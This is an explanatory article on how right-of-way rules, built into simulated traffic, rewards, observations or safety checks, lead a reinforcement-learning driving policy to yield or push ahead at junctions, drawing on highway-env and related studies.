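# How right-of-way rules in training make a reinforcement-learning driver yield or push ahead

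## What is a driving policy, and what are right-of-way rules?

A driving policy is the function in an automated car that turns what the car observes into an action, such as speeding up or braking. Engineers can write a policy by hand, train it to copy human drivers, or let it learn by trial and error in a simulator. In the third method, called reinforcement learning, a program drives, receives a score after each action, and gradually changes the policy to raise its total score. One practical reason to use it is that collecting human driving data on a large scale can cost too much (Leurent and Mercat, 2019, *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*).

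Right of way is the rule that decides which of two road users on conflicting paths goes first. Human drivers learn it from a handbook and an instructor, but a policy trained in simulation may never be given the rule in any form. It can still learn to drive as if it followed the rule, because the other cars in the simulator do. The resulting behavior depends on how those cars drive, so it may not suit a road where drivers behave differently.

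### One car at one junction

In a simple driving scene, a car must turn left at a four-way crossing while a second car approaches on the road it has to cross. The first is the ego vehicle, the car the policy controls. The second is part of the simulated traffic, which follows a fixed program and does not learn. Leurent and Mercat built a busier version of this scene in highway-env, an open-source driving simulator, and their choices make a convenient example.

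The observation is the information the policy receives at each decision, here the position, velocity and heading of up to 15 vehicles, including the ego vehicle. The action is what the policy chooses to do in response. Leurent and Mercat allowed three actions: slow down, change nothing, or speed up. An automatic controller handles the steering, so the policy mainly decides when to yield and when to go first. The reward is the policy's score, which is 1 when the car drives at its maximum speed and 0 otherwise, with −5 for a collision.

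The transition dynamics describe how the simulated world, including the other cars, changes after each action of the policy. They are usually written P(s′ | s, a), the probability that situation s′ follows when the car takes action a in situation s. In highway-env, the ego vehicle carries out its action, all the other vehicles continue their default behaviour for a moment, and then the policy chooses again. The second driver is therefore part of the policy's environment, like the grip of the tyres, and the policy can learn only by trying whether that driver will brake.

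A car that maximized only its immediate reward would never wait at a junction, because waiting earns none. Reinforcement learning therefore adds up rewards over time, and discounts later ones by multiplying them by a factor γ (gamma) for every step of delay. A smaller γ gives more weight to immediate rewards relative to later ones, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. Zhang, Kacem and colleagues, in *Safe and Rule-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving at Intersections*, used γ = 0.99 with steps of a tenth of a second, so a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% of its original value.

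The last concept is the action value, Q(s, a). *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as the expected return, the discounted sum of future rewards, when the car starts in situation s, takes action a, and follows its policy from then on. In symbols:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and V(s′) is the value of the car's next situation, averaged over everything the other cars might do. The superscript π stands for the policy.

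As an invented example of how the sum works, let γ be 0.9 and look five decisions ahead. If the ego vehicle goes at once and the second car brakes, the ego vehicle drives at full speed throughout and earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or 4.10. If it goes and the second car does not brake, it earns −5 and the episode ends. If it waits for two decisions while the second car passes and then drives off, it earns only the last three terms, or 2.20. If the second car brakes half the time, going is worth half of 4.10 minus half of 5, or −0.45. This is less than the 2.20 for waiting, so the policy should wait.

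The learning program cannot calculate this sum directly because it isn't given P, so it estimates Q from experience. Leurent and Mercat, like Zhang and colleagues, used a form of the deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in the observation and outputs an estimated value for each action. After each step, the program shifts its old estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The program repeated this over 4,000 simulated drives in Leurent and Mercat's study and 20,000 in Zhang's. The finished policy picks the action with the highest estimate.

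### Who goes first at a junction

The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a treaty signed in Vienna, defines giving way as not starting or continuing a manoeuvre that might force other drivers to change speed or direction abruptly. A driver can therefore give way without stopping, for example by crossing well ahead of an approaching car.

Traffic on a priority road goes first at a junction, and traffic from the other road must give way. Under the companion treaty on signs (United Nations, 1978), a "Priority road" sign marks the main road, and at a marked junction the other roads normally carry a "Give way" or "Stop" sign. If car A is driving along the priority road and car B comes up a side street, B waits for A, even if B reached the junction a moment earlier.

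At a yield sign (the American name for "Give way") on the side street, a driver slows to a reasonable speed and stops only when necessary to avoid interfering with other traffic, according to the US Federal Highway Administration's sign manual, *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023). At a stop sign, the driver always stops. So if A is still far away, B can pass a yield sign without stopping, but at a stop sign it must stop and look before going. If A is close, B has to wait at either sign.

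Many junctions have no signs or signals. The rule there is often priority to the right, which means that a driver gives way to vehicles coming from the right. If A is heading north and B arrives from the east, A waits because B is on A's right, but if B arrives from the west, B waits. The 1968 convention prescribes this rule for countries that drive on the right and lets other countries choose, and national practice varies. The rule doesn't determine who goes first when four cars arrive together, one on each arm, because every driver has somebody on the right.

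At an all-way stop, every approach has a stop sign, and vehicles go in order of arrival. Under the rules in Manitoba Public Insurance's *Driver's Handbook*, for the Canadian province, the vehicle that stops first goes first, and if two stop together, the one on the left yields to the one on the right. Suppose vehicle B is to the right of vehicle A. If A stops two seconds before B, A goes first. If they stop at the same moment, B goes first.

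Each of these rules places a duty on one driver, who may not obey it. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* tells learners, "Never assume that other drivers will give you the right-of-way." A policy in simulation can get very different experience, because the other cars can be programmed to give way every time.

### Four places where a rule can enter training

Engineers can put a right-of-way rule into the behaviour of the other cars, the reward, the policy's observations, or an outside check on its actions. Zhang and colleagues combined all four in one system for unmarked junctions with priority to the right.

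The programmed behaviour of the other cars is the least obvious of the four. In SUMO, a traffic simulator, a single setting for each junction determines which vehicles wait. According to SUMO's *PlainXML* documentation, "priority" makes cars on the minor road wait for those on the major one, "right_before_left" makes cars yield to those on their right, and "allway_stop" makes the junction an all-way stop. Highway-env uses a short routine that projects the paths of each pair of cars up to three seconds ahead. If the two would collide, the routine sets the target speed of the car in the lower-priority lane to zero.

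The highway-env file *Source code for highway_env.road.regulation* exempts the learning car, called the ego vehicle, from that routine's forced stop. When the ego vehicle is on the higher-priority lane, the other car brakes for it. When it is on the lower-priority lane, the program determines that it should yield but orders neither car to stop, so the ego vehicle risks a crash unless its own policy slows it down.

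Putting a rule in the reward is more direct, because the designer rewards obedience or penalizes disobedience. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) opens with the example of a car crossing a residential area with priority roads. The car gets a reward of 1 if it reaches its destination without breaking a rule, and 0 otherwise. It must stop for exactly one time unit at junctions when it is on an ordinary road, and must not stop at them when it is on a priority road. Zhang and colleagues tried two finer-grained schemes: a single penalty of 5 points in any episode with a violation, and a bonus of 0.1 for every time step the car waits properly behind the line.

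The observations can include the rule as a priority flag, an input that indicates whether another vehicle has right of way over the policy's car. In Zhang's system, the policy receives the speed, distance and priority flag of each of the five vehicles closest to the junction. The default intersection task in highway-env's *Source code for highway_env.envs.intersection_env* provides only the presence, position, velocity and heading of each vehicle. Training teaches a policy to act on a flag only if the reward or the other cars make it useful. But if priorities change from one junction to the next, a policy without the flag may face two scenes that look identical and require opposite actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this kind of partial observability among the problems that can break the method's basic assumptions.

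An outside safety check overrides the policy's actions without changing its preferences. The checker that Zhang and colleagues used applies formulas for safe driving, such as minimum distances to other vehicles. If the situation is dangerous by these formulas and the policy has not chosen to brake, the checker brakes instead. It does this both during and after training, so the policy also learns from the corrected actions. A designer could build a similar checker that tests for right of way instead of danger and holds the car at the line.

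The behaviour of the other cars can shape a policy even when the reward is unchanged, the observation contains no flag and no checker steps in, because Q averages over what the other cars do. In the invented case, the second car braked half the time and going was worth −0.45. If the second car brakes nine times in ten, going is worth 3.19, which is more than the 2.20 for waiting, so the policy should now go. Leurent and Mercat used this effect in 2019, when they changed which road had priority in training and got a policy that yielded in one case and pushed ahead in the other.

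### What "aggressive" and "yielding" mean

An aggressive policy enters a conflict as though the other car will stop, and a yielding policy slows or stops first. Both words describe only behaviour and don't imply impatience or courtesy, since the program picks the action with the highest estimated value. An observer can classify the behaviour with three measurements.

The first measurement is which car enters the junction first. Zhang and colleagues draw a conflict area bounded by the junction's stop lines, which makes this easy to record. The second is the ego vehicle's speed as it enters. Their policy chooses between 5 metres per second, 1 metre per second and a standstill, so it is easy to tell a bold entry from a cautious one. The third is the accepted gap, which is the number of seconds the next car on a conflicting path would need to reach the junction when the ego vehicle enters. If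 that car is 20 metres away and travelling at 8 metres per second, the gap is 2.5 seconds. Traffic engineers already use this quantity. PTV Group's *Modeling stop signs and toll counters* notes that the priority rules in the Vissim simulator include a minimum gap time.

The measurements need to be read together, because speed alone doesn't show whether a car is being aggressive. A car can enter an empty junction at full speed without being aggressive towards anyone, or creep out at walking pace and still make another driver brake hard. The fairest way to compare two policies is to start both from the same situation, with the same cars at the same distances and speeds, and see whether each one goes or yields.

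Aggressive driving in this sense can also be legal, as when a car on a priority road enters first, fast and with a small gap. Researchers therefore need a separate test to count violations. They usually report the infraction rate, which is the share of test episodes in which the ego vehicle violates right of way. Zhang and colleagues record an infraction when the ego vehicle is inside the conflict area while a vehicle with priority is within 30 metres or about 3 seconds of that area. This is stricter than the 1968 treaty in some cases. For example, an ego vehicle that crosses 25 metres in front of a car moving at 2 metres per second commits an infraction under this test, although the other driver is more than twelve seconds away and may not need to brake.

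## What happened when the priority road was changed in training?

The 2019 result takes up one paragraph and one figure near the end of a paper mainly about how a neural network should take in a scene where the number of cars keeps changing. Leurent and Mercat built the junction as a hard test for three network designs, then used the best one to show that changing the priority road in training changes how the car drives. The network design also affected how cautiously the car drove, with large differences between the three designs under the same priorities.

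### Three networks at one junction

Two roads cross at right angles, and the other cars start with random positions, speeds and destinations. The ego vehicle always turns left. Leurent and Mercat chose this turn because it conflicts with the most other paths and has the lowest priority. They mention similar results for separate policies that turn right or drive straight, but all the examples in the paper are of the left turn.

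All three networks learned by deep Q-learning, with the same reward for speed and the same penalty for collisions. Each had 30,000 to 34,000 adjustable numbers. Leurent and Mercat repeated the 4,000-drive training of each design with 120 random seeds, which are the starting numbers for a program's random choices. Repeating the training reduces the effect of chance, since two runs of the same network can produce noticeably different policies.

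The list network received one row of numbers per vehicle and passed all the rows through an ordinary fully connected network. Such a network treats the third row differently from the fourth, so the same scene becomes a new input whenever the cars are listed in a different order. With 14 other cars, about 87 billion orders are possible. The policy learned to accelerate, which earns immediate reward, but it made little use of the information about other cars and crashed often.

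The grid network received a map of the surroundings, divided into a 32 by 32 grid of squares, each 2 metres wide. A map doesn't list vehicles in any order, which removes that difficulty. This policy learned to brake at the junction but moved on only when the junction was completely clear, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

The third design, ego-attention, also starts from a list, but it processes every row in the same way and then combines the rows in a weighted sum:

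$$\text{output} = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Q here is the query, a vector the network computes from the ego vehicle's own row, not the action value Q(s, a). K contains a vector called a key for each vehicle, V contains the information to pass on about each vehicle, and d_k is the length of the query and key vectors, here 32. Multiplying the query by a key gives a score for that vehicle, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add to 1. If two cars have scaled scores of 2 and 0, for example, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the first car counts for much more in the sum. The order of the rows makes no difference, because each key stays with its own value.

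The attention policy earned the highest total reward. It learned to slow down at the junction and to go ahead of cars that were far enough away or slow enough. In his doctoral thesis, *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Behavioural Planning in Autonomous Driving*, Leurent (2020) adds that it crashed more often than the grid policy. He infers this from its shorter average episodes, since an episode ended before 13 steps only if there was a collision. The attention policy still earned more reward because it drove faster. Leurent notes that such aggressive behaviour may be undesirable in practice, and that a larger collision penalty could make the policy too cautious instead.

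The network design and the reward both affect how aggressively a policy drives, so a fair test of the effect of right-of-way rules has to hold them constant.

The attention weights also give some idea of what the policy responds to. The network computes two sets of weights in parallel. In Leurent and Mercat's examples, one set concentrates on cars from the left and the other on cars from the front and right. In one scene, the ego vehicle has stopped at the junction, and most of the weight is on an approaching car that might go in any direction. As soon as that car's heading shows that it is turning right, the weight drops and the ego vehicle accelerates. The policy can react directly to the heading because it is part of the observation, but it cannot react directly to right of way.

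### Two policies in the same starting position

Leurent and Mercat trained one policy with the ego vehicle on a non-priority road and another with it on a priority road. They point out that the reward does not enforce right of way in either case. The choice of priority road instead determines which simulated cars give way to the ego vehicle.

They then placed both policies in the same initial state. The policy from the non-priority road yielded to the incoming vehicles, while the one from the priority road drove more aggressively because, according to the caption, it "expects other vehicles to give way".

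A policy "expects" others to give way in the sense that it assigns a high value to going, because going usually led to high rewards in training. Whatever the network has learned about other drivers is mixed into its action values, since deep Q-learning does not build a separate forecast of what they will do.

Both networks received the same starting positions, speeds and headings, so the aggressive policy did not have a wider gap. The difference in the networks' first decisions must come from what they had learned.

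### How the simulator decides who brakes

Leurent wrote highway-env himself, and its public source code shows what happens when a road gains or loses priority. The details below come from the current version, which may differ from the one used in 2019, but the paper describes the same basic routine of forecasting collisions and making the lower-priority car brake.

The routine in highway-env runs twice per simulated second. It first releases every yielding car by resetting its target speed to the speed limit, then tests every pair of vehicles from scratch. During a three-second wait, it therefore sets the same car to yield about six times.

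For each pair of vehicles, the routine calculates where both will be at 11 moments, from 0.25 to 2.75 seconds ahead. It assumes that both keep their present speed and follow their planned routes, using a function from the simulator's source code (Farama Foundation, *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller*). At each moment, it places a rectangle over each vehicle that is 1.5 times as long as the vehicle and slightly narrower. If the two rectangles overlap at any moment, the routine treats the pair as a conflict.

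This forecast includes the ego vehicle's planned route, so a simulated car can brake for the ego vehicle's left turn before it begins, even though the ego vehicle has no turn signal. The policy lacks equivalent information about the other cars because the default observation omits their destinations.

The next step compares the priority numbers of the two vehicles' lanes. The vehicle in the lane with the lower number must yield, and if the numbers are equal, the vehicle behind must yield. In the default junction, the horizontal road from west to east has priority. The table shows the junction's priority numbers in highway-env and what they become if a programmer swaps the two roads' values.

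| Path through the junction | Default priority | After the exchange |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizontal road, straight on or right | 3 | 1 |
| Horizontal road, left | 2 | 0 |
| Vertical road, straight on or right | 1 | 3 |
| Vertical road, left (the ego vehicle's turn) | 0 | 2 |

The ego vehicle enters from the south and leaves to the west, so by default it turns left from the minor road and has the lowest priority of all. Each lane has a priority number. The ego vehicle's lane has priority 1 on the approach and priority 0 in the turn, and cars arriving on the horizontal road outrank it at both stages.

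Once the routine has determined which vehicle should yield, it sets that vehicle's target speed to zero. The effect depends on the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula from traffic research that controls the speed of the simulated cars. Leurent gives it in this form:

$$\dot{v} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{d^{*}}{d}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The left side is the car's acceleration. On the right, v is its speed, v₀ its target speed, a its maximum acceleration, d the distance to the car ahead and d* the desired distance. The exponent δ is about 4 in the code. When v₀ is close to zero, v/v₀ becomes very large and the formula gives extreme braking, which Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior* limits to 6 metres per second squared. The only other car in the formula is the one ahead in the same lane, so without the priority routine, two cars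 on crossing roads would drive into each other.

The ego vehicle is exempt from this order if it belongs to the class MDPVehicle. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the mathematical model behind reinforcement learning.) Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.action* shows that the three-action control in the default task creates a vehicle of this class.

The default task also makes conflicts likely. Before the ego vehicle appears, the program runs the other traffic for three seconds and then tries to add a "challenger", a car that will drive straight through the junction. It places the challenger on a randomly chosen arm, about as far from the junction as the ego vehicle will be. If the challenger starts on one of the three arms other than the ego vehicle's, the two cars reach the junction at nearly the same time.

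The default observation has no priority flag, so swapping the priorities without moving any cars does not immediately change it. It may change a few seconds later, because a yielding car will appear as a slow one. A policy could in principle use such clues, but only after a car has reacted.

### One conflict, traced twice

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 9 metres per second, the top speed in the default task, and is 18 metres from the point where its path crosses car B's. Car B is coming from the left on the horizontal road at 8 metres per second and is 16 metres from the same point, so both would arrive in two seconds. The numbers are invented, but the speeds are typical of the default task.

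In the first case, the ego vehicle's road is the major one. The routine forecasts an overlap two seconds ahead and compares the lanes' priorities, 3 for the ego vehicle and 1 for car B. Car B has to yield, and because it is an ordinary simulated car, the routine sets its target speed to zero. At full braking, it slows from 8 to 5 metres per second before the next check half a second later. It could stop within about 5 metres, more than 10 metres before the crossing point, but it may not need to, because the routine releases it once the forecast no longer contains a collision. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed, it crosses first and gets the full reward.

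The ego vehicle would have lost its turn if it had braked. The forecast assumes that every vehicle keeps its present speed, so an ego vehicle standing still before the crossing point is not in conflict with anyone. The routine would then release car B, and B would drive on. The simulated traffic therefore gives way to a car with priority only while that car keeps coming, and a policy trained on the major road learns from this behavior.

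By default, the ego vehicle's road is the minor one. With the same positions, speeds and forecast, the ego vehicle's lane now has priority 1 and car B's has priority 3. The routine selects the ego vehicle to yield but does nothing, because the ego vehicle belongs to the exempt class. Car B continues at 8 metres per second. If the ego vehicle also continues, they collide after two seconds, the policy receives a reward of −5 and the episode ends.

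The policy can avoid this by choosing "slower". Choosing it once halves the target speed to 4.5 metres per second, and by the speed controller's formula the ego vehicle then reaches the crossing point more than a second after B. Choosing it again one second later brings the ego vehicle almost to a standstill about 8 metres before the crossing point. Both count as yielding, although the ego vehicle stops only in the second case.

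Until one of the cars reacts, the policy observes the same thing in both versions, but going is the better choice in one and causes a crash in the other.

After the exchange in the table, the ego vehicle has priority over the horizontal road but not over all oncoming traffic. Its left turn has priority 2, while oncoming traffic driving straight through from the north has priority 3. If the ego vehicle turns across an oncoming car's path, the routine again identifies the ego vehicle as the one that should yield but takes no action. A policy trained on the major road would therefore have good reason to push ahead of cars from the side and still wait for some oncoming ones.

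### How much the comparison proves

Leurent and Mercat's comparison is an illustration that shows two policies in one starting position. They report no yielding rates, crash rates, entry speeds or accepted gaps for either policy, and do not state how many policies they trained on each kind of road or how they chose the starting position. They averaged results for the three networks over 120 seeds and plotted 95% confidence intervals, but they give no averages or confidence intervals for the priority comparison. Training runs differ by chance, so two policies could differ somewhat even if they were trained under identical rules.

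Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole effect. The difference is in the direction expected from the simulator's rules, and the code contains a clear cause: cars brake for the ego vehicle on one kind of road and not on the other. The size of the effect is much less certain, because we can't tell from the figure whether the priority-trained policy went first in nearly every conflict or only somewhat more often.

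Leurent and Mercat also do not report testing either policy under the other's rules. In such a test, the aggressive policy could crash because other cars would not brake for it, and the yielding policy could wait needlessly for cars that would brake. These outcomes are predictions from the mechanism. In his thesis, Leurent acknowledges the underlying limitation that policies of this type fit the particular scene they saw in training and cannot adapt to a different one. This is because he treats the road layout as part of the transition dynamics and leaves it out of the observation.

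At least in the current code, exchanging the priorities changes how the simulated cars treat each other as well as how they treat the ego vehicle. When the vertical road has priority, cars on the horizontal road stop for all north–south traffic, and queues may form there. The ego vehicle could then meet more cars that are already standing still, regardless of how they would have responded to the ego vehicle alone. An experimenter could separate the two effects by changing only the priorities between the ego vehicle and the other cars. Leurent and Mercat do not report such an experiment.

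The thesis repeats the comparison with the same two outcomes and adds no measurements, but it describes the reward differently, as 1 at full speed, 0 for a collision and 0.5 otherwise. Leurent explains that he avoids negative rewards because a policy might learn to crash early to escape further losses. Rescaling the 2019 reward so that −5 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1 would give 0.83 for driving below full speed, not 0.5, so the two rewards differ by more than scale. The thesis nevertheless presents its results with the same 4,000 episodes and 120 seeds as the paper, so it is unclear which reward produced them.

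Anyone repeating the experiment today with the default task in highway-env would be using a third version of the task. It now gives a partial reward for speeds between 7 and 9 metres per second and a reward of 1 on arrival. The episode also ends when the ego vehicle arrives, so a short episode no longer implies a crash. The project page, *social attention*, has a video section entitled "Effect of road priorities" and lists commands for training the three networks, but none for training with the priorities changed.

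Farama Foundation's *Intersection* warns that the simulator's simple yielding system sometimes fails, so that other cars collide and block the junction. It considers this acceptable because it is rare and the ego vehicle can wait for the episode to end. A later note on the page traces the problem to an oversight in how cars detect their neighbours. Farama Foundation's *Neighbour vehicles* says the original version of the task keeps the old detection method so that earlier results remain reproducible, while a newer version uses the corrected one. A replication would need to report which version it used, because blocked junctions reward waiting whether or not the ego vehicle's road has priority.

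No one appears to have published a direct replication of the priority comparison. Later researchers have reused the junction, usually without changing its priorities. *Self-Awareness Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Road Traffic Junction Driving* (2022), for example, uses the non-priority case from the 2019 comparison to study the safety of the learned driving. The ego vehicle again comes from the south and must turn left within 13 seconds, while the horizontal road has right of way.

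## Why can one reward produce both yielding and aggressive drivers?

The 2019 experiment varied which road had priority while keeping the reward the same. That reward could produce both yielding and aggressive drivers because the other cars' braking determined how often driving on at full speed ended in a crash.

Researchers call such a set-up a contextual Markov decision process, which is a family of decision problems with the same observations and actions. The context is whatever differs between the problems, here the choice of priority road. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, let the context change only the transition dynamics and keep the reward fixed. Exchanging the priority roads does the same. If c stands for the context, the best achievable action value is:

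$$Q^*_c(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_c(\cdot\mid s,a)}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*_c(s',a')\right]$$

The maximum means that the car takes the best available action from the next situation onwards. The c appears on P and Q but not on R. If V*(s′) stands for that maximum, the difference between the values of the same action on the major and the minor road is:

$$Q^*_{\text{major}}(s,a) - Q^*_{\text{minor}}(s,a) = \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{major}}}\left[V^*_{\text{major}}(s')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{minor}}}\left[V^*_{\text{minor}}(s')\right]\right)$$

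The immediate reward cancels out, so the difference comes entirely from what happens next. The penalty for a collision is 5 points on either road, and the priority rule changes only how often the ego vehicle collides.

### An invented junction with ten steps

An invented example shows where the policy switches from waiting to going. An episode has ten steps and no discounting, so a point counts the same at every step. The ego vehicle earns 1 point for each step at full speed and nothing for a slower step. A crash subtracts 5 points and ends the episode. A second car approaches on a crossing road, and q is the probability that it will give way if the ego vehicle keeps coming.

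If the ego vehicle goes and the other car gives way, it earns 10 points. If the other car doesn't give way, the ego vehicle drives for two steps and then crashes, which makes 2 − 5, or −3. On average, going is worth:

$$Q(\text{go}) = 10q - 3(1-q) = 13q - 3$$

Waiting takes four steps and earns 6 points, whatever the other driver would have done. Going earns 13q − 3 points on average, where q is the probability that the other driver gives way, so going is better when q exceeds 9/13, or about 0.69. Going earns 10 points in traffic that always gives way and −3 in traffic that never does.

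The threshold depends on the crash penalty. With a penalty of 20 points instead of 5, a failed attempt to go earns −18, the average for going becomes 28q − 18, and going is better than waiting only if q exceeds 0.86.

A deep Q-network has to learn these values from individual crossings and crashes. When q is far from the threshold, the network soon learns the right action, but near the threshold, chance strongly affects which action it learns. At q = 0.7 and the original penalty, going is worth 6.1 and waiting 6, while each attempt at going returns either 10 or −3. The network would need about 3,500 attempts before the typical error in its average fell to 0.1, the difference between the two values. That is close to the 4,000 drives in Leurent and Mercat's training, so two runs in such traffic could easily produce opposite policies.

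### Why obedient traffic leaves no reason to look

Drivers can also slow down a little and see what the other car does. Suppose the ego vehicle can slow for one step and look. If the other car is giving way, the ego vehicle then drives on and earns 9 points. If not, it waits as before and earns 6. Looking is worth:

$$Q(\text{look}) = 9q + 6(1-q) = 6 + 3q$$

This is never worse than waiting. Going without looking is better only when 13q − 3 exceeds 6 + 3q, or when q is above 0.9.

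| Action | q = 0 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 | q = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go | −3 | −0.4 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 10 |
| Wait | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Look, then decide | 6 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 9 |

Looking loses the driver one point when the other car would have given way anyway, and saves it nine points when the other car would not have. If the other car gives way 90% of the time (q = 0.9), the losses and savings balance on average. In perfectly obedient traffic (q = 1), looking loses a point every time and never saves any, so training steers the policy away from looking.

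Raising the crash penalty helps less than one might expect. With a penalty of 20 points, the threshold for going without looking rises from 0.9 to 0.96. For a penalty of C points, it is:

$$q > \frac{4+C}{5+C}$$

If traffic gives way 99 times out of 100, the penalty would have to exceed 95 points to keep the policy looking. If every car gives way, no penalty is large enough, because the policy never incurs it. Including a few cars in training that do not give way has more effect than raising the penalty. With the 20-point penalty, slightly more than one such car in 25 is enough.

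The example may overstate the value of looking. In highway-env, an ego vehicle that slows to look can lose its turn because the other car stops yielding, and it then earns less than 9 points. If this always happened, looking would be worth no more than waiting, and the threshold for going without looking would fall back to 0.69.

A policy trained only at q = 1 also has no experience of a car that keeps coming. Even if it did slow down and look, its action values for that situation would be guesses extrapolated from situations in which the other car braked.

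### The unequal costs of a mismatch

If the policy that learned to go in perfectly obedient traffic then drove where only one car in five gives way, it would crash in 80% of conflicts and average −0.4 points. A policy that learned to wait among cars that never gave way wouldn't crash in traffic where they all do, but it would lose time by waiting and earn 6 points instead of a possible 10.

The bold policy earns 6.4 points less than it would by waiting, and the cautious policy earns 4 points less than it would by going. These losses are close because the crash penalty is small, equal to the reward for five steps of driving. With the 20-point penalty, the bold policy averages −12.4 points, which is 18.4 less than it would earn by waiting, while the cautious policy still earns only 4 less than it would by going. The bold policy's crash rate is 80% under both penalties.

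These errors also show up in different measurements. The waiting policy would get a perfect score on a test that counts only collisions, but the time it wasted would show in its average speed or delay.

The policy that looks first earns 6.6 points at q = 0.2, more than either of the other policies, and 9 at q = 1, one point below the best. A designer who doesn't know how drivers will behave has good reason to want this policy, but training in obedient traffic selects against it.

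### Training on both roads with the priority hidden or visible

Training one policy on both kinds of road does not solve the problem if the policy has no priority flag. Suppose half the episodes put the ego vehicle on a priority road, where the other car always gives way, and half on a minor road, where it never does. The policy's observations are the same on both roads when it has to decide, so going is worth 3.5 on average and waiting is worth 6. A policy that can only go or wait will therefore always wait, even on the priority road, where the other car would have braked.

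If the policy can see the flag, it can go on the priority road and wait on the minor one, for an average of 8 points. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) points out that such information only has to indicate how one context relates to another, not describe the exact change in the dynamics. A flag with two values is enough here because the policy can learn from experience what each value implies.

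Benad and colleagues call contexts "non-overlapping" if every policy that can't see the context falls short of the best result by at least some fixed amount in at least one of them. The example in which the driver doesn't look fits this definition. Always going falls 9 points short on the minor road, and always waiting falls 4 points short on the priority road. Going at random with probability 4/13 falls about 2.8 points short on average on each road, and any other probability gives a larger shortfall on one of them.

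Hidden context doesn't always reduce the reward this much. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of cases. In the first, progress in one context means moving away from the goal in another, so a policy that must act the same way in identical situations can do arbitrarily badly. In the second, a single policy can make progress in every context. Looking moves the junction towards the second kind. A driver that looks earns 7.5 points on average without the flag, only half a point less than the policy with the flag, because the other car's braking shows which road has priority.

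However, whether the policy learns to look depends on the mix of training episodes. If 95% of the episodes are on the priority road and the flag is hidden, going scores an average of 9.35 points and looking scores 8.85, so the policy learns to go and crashes in every minor-road episode. Its average score is high and its overall crash rate is only 5%, so readers could easily miss the failure in a report that doesn't separate the two roads. With the flag, the policy would average 9.8 points and never crash.

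*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) calls the general difficulty "implicit partial observability". A policy's observations may describe every car perfectly and still not identify which version of the world, or context, it is in. Benad and colleagues tested a system that infers the context from recent experience. On contexts held out from training, it scored 58.1% higher on average than domain randomization, which trains one policy across varied contexts. Their tasks were simulated control problems, some with motors that could be wired in reverse, so the result supports the general mechanism but doesn't measure how large the effect is in driving.

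They also warn that a small error in inferring the context can trigger completely the wrong behaviour. A priority flag carries a similar risk if it reports the legal rule and drivers don't follow it. When 80% of cars give way to a vehicle that has priority, a driver that relies on the flag earns 7.4 points, while one that looks first earns 8.4. Going without looking is justified only if more than 90% of the cars the flag marks as yielding actually yield.

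### Right of way as a way to break a tie

So far the other car has followed a fixed program. If both drivers choose for themselves, the junction becomes a version of the game of chicken, in which each driver wants the other to give way and both lose badly if neither does. The table uses the points from the example, with car A's points first.

| | B goes | B waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A goes | −3, −3 | 10, 6 |
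| A waits | 6, 10 | 0, 0 |

The zeros assume that two waiting cars stand still for all ten steps. Waiting earned 6 points earlier because the simulated car drove off once the ego vehicle had stopped, but a second car with the waiting policy doesn't drive off.

In *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, Puelma Touzel (2026) describes standard chicken using two cars at an intersection, where a driver does better if both stop than if only that driver stops. The table reverses this order, following Sugden's *Coordination* (2005). Sugden assumes that if both drivers slow down at a crossroads, they still have to settle who goes first, which is worse for both than if only one had slowed. He calls this a leader game. His order seems to fit a junction better, since nothing is gained when both cars stop instead of one.

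With either order, there are two stable outcomes: A goes while B waits, or B goes while A waits. In each, neither driver can do better by changing only its own action. The table scores both drivers by the same rules, so it doesn't determine which outcome they should choose.

Without a rule, two identical drivers could choose at random. In this table, going and waiting earn a driver the same on average when the other driver goes with a probability of 10/19, or about 0.53. If both drivers go with that probability, they crash in about 28% of meetings, both wait in another 22%, and average about 3.2 points each. If a rule always gives one of them priority, the driver who goes first earns 10 and the other earns 6, so a driver who has priority half the time averages 8.

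The rule works because it gives the drivers a shared signal. Puelma Touzel uses traffic lights and yielding to the right as examples. If the other driver follows the signal, a driver whose signal is "go" earns 10 by going and 0 by waiting, while one whose signal is "wait" earns 6 by waiting and −3 by going. Neither driver has a reason to disobey, even without a fine. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium because a common signal links the two drivers' choices.

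Priority to the left would work as well as priority to the right if every driver followed it. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) defines a convention as one of several possible equilibria in a coordination game, and calls two conventions incompatible if a mixture of them is no longer an equilibrium. Suppose car A follows priority to the right and car B follows priority to the left. If B comes from A's right, each believes that the other should go, so both wait and block each other. If B comes from A's left, each believes that it has priority, so both go and can collide.

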